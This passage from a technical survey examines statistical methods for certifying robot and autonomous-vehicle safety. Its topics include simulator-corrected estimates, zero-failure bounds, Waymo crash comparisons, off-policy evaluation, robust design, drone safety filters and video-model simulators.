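Statisticians call the weighted form of this correction the method of control variates, and driving researchers used it before SureSim. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimated a vehicle's crash rate by estimating its difference from a known quantity. The closer that difference is to zero, the less the estimate varies.

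Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, paired real drives with simulations that reconstruct the recorded scene. With n pairs, k simulation-only runs and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from real data alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while 0.9 removes 81%.

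Their simulator did much better than that on one measure, the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 extra simulations gave an interval as tight as 807 real drives would have. But the interval is for the average distance, which doesn't bound the chance of a collision.

At the other extreme, Luo and colleagues compared how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands in reality and in simulation. The correlation over 200 pairs was 0.07, so using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. They then used some of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because the pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

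Badithela and colleagues point out that the *Sim2Val* intervals may be too narrow if the variance estimated from the pairs is too low. When they tried the method with one simulator standing in for reality, the intervals appeared to miss the true average more often as they added simulations. SureSim's intervals are the safer choice for a certificate with a stated δ.

Exact pairs can be hard to get because each real scene must be recreated in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a learned prediction. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to stack two blocks. The team trained a network to predict success from a picture of the starting position, first on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real starting positions without running the robot. The estimated success rate is the average prediction over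 the 200 photographs plus the average error (outcome minus prediction) over the real runs. The prediction for each real run came from a network that had not trained on that run.

The 5,000 simulated runs came from a different policy, which does no harm because they affect only the predictions. Older runs are therefore still useful after retraining. In a driving experiment, records from five earlier versions of a policy helped to evaluate the sixth, which had only 200 tests. The variance of the estimate was 38.4% lower than with the 200 tests alone, equivalent to having about 325 tests. The "real" results in that experiment came from a detailed simulator, so the reduction could be different on a road.

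### Right on average, wrong case by case

Developers often support a simulator by showing that its average scores match reality. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.97 between real and simulated scores over 22 combinations of robot and task. This shows that the simulated scores distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. The rectifier's variance, however, depends on how well the simulator predicts which runs of one task will fail, which this correlation doesn't measure.

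Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five policies for a low-cost robot arm on the same 45 table layouts in simulation and in reality. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but it overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points, and simulated and real outcomes on the same layout matched only 56% to 91% of the time.

The published counts are enough to calculate the effect of the unweighted correction. The variance of the differences, averaged over the five policies, is about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the real outcomes alone. The correction would therefore have made the typical interval about 14% wider, even though the simulator ranks the policies perfectly. It would have narrowed the interval for the policy that had 91% agreement.

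*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends stating whether an evaluation includes paired real trials and, if so, how many. The correlation between the simulated and real results in those pairs would also be worth reporting, because it determines how much the simulation contributed.

### Rare failures and changed conditions

Suppose a sensor fault that is missing from the simulator causes a crash in 1% of real stops. There is a 37% chance that 100 paired runs include no such crash. If every pair is then safe in both the real trial and the simulation, the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero, and the textbook interval is narrow and centred on the simulator's estimate, which might be 99.99%.

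A valid bound has to allow for mismatches that the trials haven't revealed. The real safety probability p is at least the simulated one minus the chance that a run is safe in simulation but not in reality. After 100 pairs with no such run, that chance could still be up to 3% at 95% confidence. The lower bound on p therefore can't exceed about 97%, and 100 safe real stops would have given the same bound without a simulator. The 3% can serve as the allowance α from the section on pessimistic simulation, where engineers had no method for finding α.

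Both *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* estimate only averages and leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work. Both also require the test conditions to be a random sample of those the policy will meet in use, but operators of test fleets often seek out interesting or dangerous scenes. If the braking simulator overstates safety by 2 points on dry roads and 20 on wet ones, pairs collected only in dry weather will correct the wet-road results by 2 points instead of 20.

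The correction also applies to only one policy. If engineers train that policy further in the simulator, they need new pairs, because the new policy may exploit different errors. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, using learned simulators of two walking and running tasks. The simulators ranked 45 policies well, but when ten policies for each task were trained further inside them, the policies' average performance in the original environment fell on both tasks.

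## How much real data each route needs

Direct testing and the paired correction both need new real trials whenever the policy changes. With direct testing, certifying a failure probability of at most ε at 95% confidence takes about 3/ε real runs if none fail (the 3 is ln(1/0.05)). For one in a million, that means about 3 million runs for each policy. Pessimistic simulation and robust design use real data to describe the machine, and one description can serve many policies.

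### Outcomes and measurements

Suppose ten policies all press the brake pedal fully and differ only in how far from the obstacle they start braking. Testing each one takes 299 clean stops, or 2,990 in total. For 95% confidence that all ten certificates are true, the total rises to 5,280.

The pessimistic simulator is based on 299 deceleration measurements, the lowest of which was 4.4 m/s². The same measurements can be used for all ten policies. They are enough to certify every policy that starts braking at least 11.4 m away, and engineers can choose among those policies after seeing the data without any statistical correction.

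By contrast, 299 safe stops from 12 m certify only distances of 12 m or more, not 11.5 m. If the worst deceleration had been 6 m/s², the deceleration measurements would have certified about 8.3 m, but the outcome trials would still have certified only 12 m or more. The trials certify longer distances only because safety rises with distance. A swerving policy can hit the obstacle by steering too little or roll over by steering too much, so trials at one steering setting certify only that setting.

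For a single policy, measuring the deceleration in each stop reduces the number of stops needed only if the engineers also assume something about the machine. If they assume that decelerations follow a bell curve, 30 measured stops can replace 299. Under the standard tables, the average must then be at least 3.06 standard deviations above the 4.17 m/s² limit, which an average of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would satisfy. But if an oil patch lowers the deceleration to 3 m/s² once in 50 stops, the certificate is false, and there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 stops hits the oil.

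### A task with ten steps

The braking car has only one unknown number, but most tasks have many, and the data have to cover all of them. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the policy gets through each one safely 95% of the time. The chance of a safe run is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. Suppose also that the engineers have recorded 1,000 transitions (single steps, each marked safe or unsafe) and that the observed rates match the true ones. The table shows what they can certify, using the lower ends of two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are slightly stricter than the one-sided bounds used so far.

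| Use of the 1,000 transitions | Observed | Lower bound per step | Lower bound for a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 whole runs | 60 of 100 runs safe | – | 50% |
| One pooled interval | 950 of 1,000 steps safe | 93.5% | 51% |
| Ten states, 100 steps each | 95 of 100 safe in each | 88.7% | 30% |
| The same, with 95% joint confidence | 95 of 100 safe in each | 85.6% | 21% |

Pooling gives the highest figure but assumes that every step is equally safe. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the average is still 95% per step, but only 50% of runs are safe. The pooled certificate of 51% is then false, and more data would raise it further above the true 50%, to about 57% with 10,000 transitions. Counting whole runs avoids this problem because each result covers all ten steps.

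The ten separate intervals allow for differences between the steps, but multiplying their lower ends gives a very pessimistic figure. That figure is right only if the data overstated the policy's performance in all ten states at once, which is very unlikely. A rough calculation that lets the ten errors partly cancel gives about 52% from the same data, so most of the pessimism comes from treating each state's worst case separately. Interval models do this because the worst case can then be calculated one state at a time. Limiting the errors jointly would make that calculation harder.

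The gap is just as large when nothing fails. To certify a 99% success rate for the whole run, the engineers need 299 runs without a failure, or 2,990 transitions. With ten separate intervals, they need about 2,980 transitions without a failure in each state, or 29,800 in total. That rises to about 52,700 if the confidence level must apply to all ten intervals jointly. In general, if ε is the allowed failure probability for the whole run, testing a task with T steps directly takes about 3T/ε transitions, while separate intervals for T states take about 3T²/ε.

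The intervals become worthwhile when the designer wants to choose among many policies. With two possible actions in each of the ten states, there are 1,024 policies but only 20 combinations of state and action. About 119,000 clean transitions would certify all 1,024 policies jointly at 99%, while testing every policy directly with the same joint confidence would take about 10 million. If a team needs only one certified policy, 299 fresh runs of its final choice are still enough.

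### A comparison on a simulated drone

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn, which designs and certifies a policy from the same data, with the interval model. They tested both on a drone that had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, in flights of 64 steps. They used 5 to 200 recorded sequences of wind disturbances and repeated the experiment 100 times for each amount of data, at 99.2% confidence.

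With 50 sequences, the average certified probability of success was above 64% for Pick-to-Learn and 38% for the interval model. Flying a finished policy 50 times without a failure would certify about 91% at the same confidence. Pick-to-Learn's figure is lower because it used some of the 50 sequences to design the policy.

The interval model learned from 3,200 separate gusts, 64 in each sequence. It still gave the weaker certificate, probably because small worst-case allowances add up over 64 steps, as they did over ten steps.

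Pick-to-Learn also used an interval model to design its policies, but with much narrower intervals, each set at only 50% confidence. It could use such narrow intervals because its certificate does not require them to contain the true probabilities. Its policies also succeeded more often, especially when there were few sequences, because the other design needed wide intervals for its guarantee and they made it too cautious.

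The test was simulated, using known equations of motion and gusts from a standard turbulence model. The computer replayed the recorded gusts against each new policy. The Pick-to-Learn certificate also applies to a single starting point, whereas one interval model gives a bound for every starting cell.

### Miles without a death

Road safety shows what 3/ε means when failures are very rare. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

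That is the best case, because by the same method one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to be in about 96 fatal accidents. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

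Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a policy matches that rate.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is nearly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody died. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in roughly the first 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either.

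Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but the two rates count different things. The national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle, while the Waymo figure counts any fatal crash that a Waymo car was in. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure counts one death, but counting as the Waymo figure does would give two, one for each vehicle. Waymo notes the same problem for crashes of all kinds. In 2022, for every million miles Americans drove, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

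*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, allows a fairer comparison. Its data for human drivers in four urban areas, excluding motorways, show about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have 2.8 cases in 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two. Neither comparison establishes whether Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers, because two events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles.

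The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. A fleet with exactly two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles to match the rate in the four urban areas, about half the 578 million needed to match the 2013 national rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles.

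The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer with an injured pedestrian.

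Waymo made these calculations itself, and they involve choices such as raising the human injury rate to account for estimated unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported about 22% of them to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

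There were no deaths in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of no deaths.

The advantage was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on only two crashes. An average over cities would be a poor guide to a new city, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Those companies cannot be compared because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the national reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

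### What the critics dispute

In January 2026, Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety. The institute's study six months later partly addresses that complaint, but it still relies on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied.

Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Teoh and colleagues left motorways out of both sets of data, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes were still on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without knowing how many miles each group drove on such roads, nobody can tell how much this difference affects the comparison.

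Koopman pointed out that robotaxis drive around half their miles in California with no passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. This does bias the injury figures. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars injured nobody, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. The bias affects the 68% reduction less because that figure includes crashes that only damaged property.

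A report from Hunter College and Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion, finding that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Miller objects that one crash makes up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo. If the case rests on three crashes, random variation means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. So the report's data cannot show whether Waymo is more or less dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers.

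### When the software changes

All these figures combine many versions of the software. Lorenzo Strigini noted, in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused this.

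Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, and that studies of older safety technology also combine versions. It describes the total as a measure of the fleet's effect on road safety so far, and relies on a separate review to decide whether a new version is ready. This is a reasonable defence of the total, but in making it Waymo concedes that the total does not certify the version on the road today. The institute's study is even further from certifying that version, because it covers only the oldest 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the total.

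How long a reset would take depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At 4 million a week, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it matches the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. A version as safe as its predecessors would have about an 85% chance of passing. Showing that it matches the human rate for deaths would take 69 weeks without a death, and the software would probably have changed again by then.

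Recorded crashes can help because engineers can replay them with any version of the software. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. No fleet could gather that many fatal crashes quickly by driving. But the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome when the software drives differently from the original driver.

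### Testing one policy with another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from runs recorded under an old one. The simplest method that needs no model is importance sampling. It gives each recorded run a weight, which is how much more likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

w = (π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)) × … × (π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)).

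π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The machine responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its response probabilities cancel out of the ratio. If each safe run scores 1 and each unsafe run 0, the average of score times weight is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's p, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

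The weights cause difficulty because they multiply. Suppose a policy chooses between hard and gentle braking at each of ten steps. The old policy brakes hard half the time and the new one 90% of the time. The new policy brakes hard at all ten steps in 35% of its runs, but the old one does so only once in 1,024 runs, and that run gets a weight of 357. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 old runs give about as much information as 7 runs of the new policy. If the new policy instead brakes hard 60% of the time, they give about as much as 680.

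A strict certificate can also carry over to a new policy if the change is small. If no run is more than c times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the new policy's failure probability is at most c times the old policy's. Suppose 299 runs without a failure have certified the old policy at 99%. If the new policy brakes hard 52.5% of the time, c is 1.05^10, or about 1.63, and the certificate falls to 98.4%. If it brakes hard 60% of the time, the certificate falls to 93.8%, and at 90% it no longer guarantees anything.

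Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, gave up the strict guarantee to get useful bounds from less data. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new data set of the same size from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, and estimates the new policy's performance from each one. Their lower bound is the value that 5% of 2,000 such estimates fall below. The chance that this bound is too high is approximately 5%, but it can be larger with few runs, so Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe".

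They combined the bootstrap with a model in two ways. The first method fits a model of the machine to the recorded runs and simulates the new policy in it. The second keeps the importance weights and uses the model only to reduce noise, much as the paired correction uses a simulator, so a wrong model does not bias the result once there is enough data.

On two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and steering a point around cliffs, both methods generally gave tighter bounds from fewer runs than importance sampling alone. Their error rates were close to or below 5%, except with only a couple of runs.

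The gain depends on the model. In the cliff task, Hanna and colleagues also tried a type of model that could not represent the true motion, and the first method converged to a bound that was too low, however much data it had. They warn that a wrong model could also make the bound too high. They derived a limit on this error, but in practice it is too large to subtract from the bound. A model also has to predict the effects of actions the old policy never tried. In the hill task, they assumed such actions left the car where it was, which made the estimates pessimistic.

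The bootstrap has another weakness for safety certificates. If none of the recorded runs ended in a crash, none of the 2,000 new data sets contains one either. Importance sampling that divides by the total weight then estimates p at 100% for each of them, so the lower bound is also 100%, whether there were 10 runs or 10,000. The zero-failure formula would give a lower bound of 74% for 10 direct runs.

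Importance sampling also fails for policies that always take the same action in a given state, as the braking network does. Any recorded run in which the old policy pressed the pedal even slightly differently gets a weight of zero. Hanna and colleagues recommend the first method in this case, so the bound depends entirely on the fitted model.

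## Whether a bound proved in the model holds for the real system

A certificate from pessimistic simulation holds for the real car only if the simulator is actually pessimistic, and one from robust design holds only if the uncertainty set contains the car's real behaviour. Engineers often support these conditions with too few measurements, or with measurements from the wrong situations, which makes many simulation-based guarantees weak. Robust design avoids the problems caused by drawing noise at random and by training in a flawed simulator, but it shares simulation's other problems.

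### From one step to a whole run

Engineers often measure a model's error over one step, such as a tenth of a second, and build the uncertainty set from the results. But a certificate has to cover a whole run. If each step has a chance ε of falling outside the set, a run of H steps stays inside with a probability of at least

1 − Hε.

At ε = 1% and H = 100, this is zero. A better formula would not help, because a machine that leaves the set exactly once per run, at a random step, has a 1% chance of leaving at each step and never finishes a run inside. If the escapes were independent, 37% of runs would stay inside, but single-step measurements cannot show whether they are. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying inside for the whole run, ε has to be 0.01%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent measurements.

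The one-step method of Akella and colleagues has this problem. Their 600 measurements of the wheeled robot give a set that covers 99.5% of single steps, but a run lasts up to 200 steps. The 0.5% chance of leaving the set at each step could add up to 100% over 200 steps, so the lower bound on the share of runs that stay inside is zero. For the walking robot, the set covers 97% of steps, and only 0.2% of runs would stay inside it even if escapes at different steps were independent. Covering 99% of 200-step runs would take about 60,000 measurements.

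An escape doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, so both robots may well be much safer than these figures suggest. But once an error exceeds the limit, the proof no longer covers the rest of the run.

Robust design has the same problem when its set comes from single-step data, because its proof also holds only if every step stays inside the set. The problem doesn't arise for unknowns that stay constant during a run, such as the car's mass, because an interval that contains the mass at the first step also contains it at the hundredth.

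Engineers can also record the largest one-step error in each of 299 whole runs. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of new runs will then stay within the highest recorded value. At 100 steps per run, this takes 29,900 steps, almost the same amount of driving as before, but the steps within a run no longer have to be independent. The braking measurements worked this way, since each covered a full stop.

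### Measurements from the wrong situations

An error limit applies to the kinds of states and commands that the engineers sampled. Akella and colleagues sampled positions and commands at random, but the controller they later certified chose its own commands and may have used some much more often than the random sampling did.

Suppose the model is least accurate when the robot turns sharply near top speed, and only 0.5% of random commands make it do so. The limit could then be wrong for all of these commands and still cover 99.5% of random steps. But a controller that drives this way in 10% of its steps would leave the set in all of them. Akella and colleagues expect the right sampling procedure to differ from machine to machine and leave much of that work for the future.

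This affects robust design just as much, since a set built from the same measurements misses whatever they missed. It can also affect methods that use complete runs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, compute lower and upper bounds on how often a learned policy breaks its safety rules, then train it further in situations where it may be unsafe. Afterward, the bounds were 9% and 18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and 10% and 15% for a simulated cart that balances a pole. The proof assumes that the runs collected during training represent those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", although they also list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safe learning. They ran both tests in simulation, where the assumption is easy to satisfy.

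One reply is to bound the model's error at every state instead of at typical ones. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a function g(x, u) that limits how far the machine's average next state can be from the model's prediction. It applies to every state x in a bounded region and every command u on a list. The method has four steps:

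1. Choose sample states so densely that every state in the region is close to one of them.
2. Try every command from each sample state many times (1,000 in their main test), and average the results to remove most of the noise.
3. Fit a simple function that lies above all the measured gaps.
4. Raise the function to cover the states in between, using smoothness constants, and to allow for the noise that remains in the averages.

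The smoothness constants are Lipschitz constants, which the interval method for nonlinear machines also needs. If the gap is 5 mm at a sample state and can change by at most 0.1 mm for every millimetre the state moves, it is at most 7 mm anywhere within 20 mm of that state. The limit still applies to a new policy as long as it stays in the region.

Sangeerth and colleagues used the function to design a controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

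However, this test used Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, in place of the real system, and a second test with a pendulum used another simulator, PyBullet. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements of real machines to future work, and such measurements would be hard to get. With the published spacing, covering the TurtleBot's region takes at least 4.9 million sample states, each tested with 441 commands and 1,000 repeats per command. This adds up to more than two trillion steps, or nearly 700 years of driving at 0.01 seconds per step. The team reports 8.7 hours of data collection, so it presumably took a shortcut, such as assuming that the robot moves the same way everywhere on the floor.

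The guarantee holds with about 96% confidence, and it also covers only the average next state. If a robot veers left in half its runs and right in the other half, its average path can pass safely between two obstacles while every run hits one. The team also estimated the smoothness constants from data, so it could have missed an abrupt change between two samples, such as the edge of a patch of ice, where a road can lose most of its grip within a few centimetres.

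### Random noise and the worst noise

A correct set does not make a simulator pessimistic if the simulator draws its errors from the set at random, as the one-step method does, because random errors partly cancel over a run. Suppose the set allows a robot to end each step up to 1 mm left or right of where the model predicts. After 200 steps without steering corrections, uniformly random errors typically leave the simulated robot about 8 mm off course. A real robot with a slightly bent axle might drift 0.5 mm to the left at every step. Each error is well inside the set, but together they add up to 100 mm. Even a million simulated runs would almost certainly not include one that ends that far off course.

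Robust design doesn't have this weakness. It has to allow for a push of the full 1 mm in the same direction at every step, or in whatever pattern does the most harm, so it covers the bent axle.

But this also makes robust design much harder. The wheeled robot of Akella and colleagues can move at most 6.6 mm in one step, while their error limit was 0.198, a single number that combines metres and radians. Taken literally, this limit lets an opponent shift the robot by 198 mm per step. No controller could then keep it away from the obstacles, so robust design would have found no solution for the error set used to obtain the random simulator's 99% certificate. Most of the measured error was probably in the robot's heading, so separate limits for position and heading might make the set small enough to use.

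In the body of the paper, Akella and colleagues claim only that controllers with a high chance of being safe in the simulator "should likely" have a high chance of being safe on hardware. That is a reasonable expectation, but they don't prove it. In the abstract they promise controllers with "an arbitrarily high probability of realizing desired safe behavior on system hardware", a stronger claim that their proofs do not support. The direct evidence about the hardware comes from real trials, the 40 and 10 successful runs.

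### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

Training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors, like the one that brakes hard because the simulator leaves out wheel locking. Suppose a team has 1,000 policies that are equally safe in reality, and the simulator's errors about them are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The policy with the best simulated result will look about 3.2 points safer than it is.

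Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, derived a limit on the damage. They score a policy by adding up its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is just below 1, and at γ = 0.99 roughly the next 100 steps matter. To measure the simulator's error, they take the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state and add up the differences. The largest such total for any state and action is e. If R is the largest reward for one step, the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best possible policy in reality by at most

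2γRe/(1 − γ)².

The square is there because the simulator can be wrong at each of about 100 steps, and each error can affect the rewards of the 100 steps after it. The factor of 2 is there because the simulator can overestimate the selected policy and underestimate a better one.

Suppose the braking policy earns 1 for every safe step and nothing after a crash. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100 and the bound is 19,800e. This reaches 100 when e is about 0.005, so for any larger error the bound is vacuous, because it allows the simulator's favourite policy to score nothing at all. (Chow and colleagues also allow rewards as low as −R, which doubles the range of scores and raises the threshold to about 0.01.)

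When e is 0.005, the simulator assigns only 0.25% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. If an action has ten possible next states, the statistical bound that Chow and colleagues suggest for estimating e falls to 0.005, at 95% confidence, only after about 800,000 measurements of that action in a single state.

Their simplest remedy is to subtract γR/(1 − γ) times the local error from the reward at each step, which at γ = 0.99 is 99R times the error. Every policy's score in the adjusted simulator is then at most its score in reality. This makes the simulator pessimistic, in the sense used earlier, for the whole class of policies, so training can't exploit the simulator's errors to inflate a policy's score.

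Robust design also gives a guaranteed score, and it looks for the policy that scores best under the worst probabilities the error limits allow. Its guaranteed score for any policy is at least as high as the adjusted simulator's, so the team can approve some policies that it would reject using the simulator, but robust design takes more computation. With either method, the team keeps its existing policy unless the new one's guaranteed score is higher.

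Both remedies assume that the error limits are correct for every state and action. If the limits are wrong anywhere, optimisation can exploit what the uncertainty set leaves out, just as it can exploit a mistake in a simulator. For example, the set might include every level of grip but leave out wheel locking.

### Effects that nobody modelled

If nobody thinks of an effect, both the simulator and the uncertainty set can omit it, and then neither a worst-case proof nor any number of rollouts will cover it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with small four-rotor drones in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

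The safety filter computes in advance the heights and vertical speeds from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling, despite any unexplained forces up to a fixed limit. At the edge of this safe region, a safe controller overrides the learned one.

As long as the forces stayed within the limit, the filter kept the drone safe even when the policy was very poor. In one flight, the learned controller started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall above the floor. After about a minute of practice, the learned controller was roughly following its target height.

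In another experiment, the filter allowed for up to 2 m/s² of unexplained acceleration, which amply covered the model's usual errors. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a floor fan angled slightly upward at the drone. The drone used extra power to stay level in the wind, which changed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. This effect grew stronger near the floor, and the drone hit the ground repeatedly. The worst-case calculation was correct for every disturbance the filter allowed for, but the fan's effect was not among them.

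Fisac and colleagues address this problem by checking the model during flight. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at new points from nearby measurements. It estimates the probability that the unexplained force at the drone's current height and speed is still within the limit. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over immediately, even in the middle of the safe region. When the team repeated the fan experiment with this check, the drone stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight and never hit the ground.

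The check also helps when the safe region is calculated from too little data. In a third experiment, the system recalculated its limits from the first 10 seconds of flight and got a safe region that was too large. The check then intervened several times and kept the drone away from the floor. Recalculating from 20 seconds of data corrected the region, and the check did not need to intervene again.

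This check gives only a local guarantee, which limits the chance that the drone's safety margin shrinks at the current moment. Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic for avoiding unexplored regions. They also derived a stronger guarantee that covers the future of the flight, but it requires computing the probability that the limit holds at many points simultaneously, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25.

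A check must also detect a problem early enough for the car to respond. Suppose the braking car relies on a deceleration of at least 4.4 m/s² and starts braking 11.4 m from the obstacle. If the road allows only 3.5 m/s², the sensors may detect this within a fraction of a second, but the car needs 14.3 m to stop and will hit the obstacle. A brief hard press of the brakes 20 m away would have revealed the problem while there was still room to stop.

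### Video models as simulators

Since 2025, many robotics researchers have used video models as simulators. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy then reacts to those images. The model needs no hand-written physics or 3D models of objects, so a tester can add a new object to a scene by editing a picture.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's Veo 2 in this way and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. When the team added unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds, the model also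 predicted which changes would reduce performance most.

An underestimate keeps a lower bound valid, but another model or policy may produce an overestimate. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that the video models it used for comparison often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. According to the line fitted to those models' results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The paper's own model had almost no bias on average, but its predictions for individual policy-task pairs were still off by about 7 percentage points.

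Most of this research aims to rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main goal as agreement between the model's results and real ones, and uses the correlation across policies as a key measure. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 for six video models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with the real success rates of six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In that test, the video model received the actions that the policy had taken in the real session, so the policy never reacted to generated images and errors in them could not change its actions.

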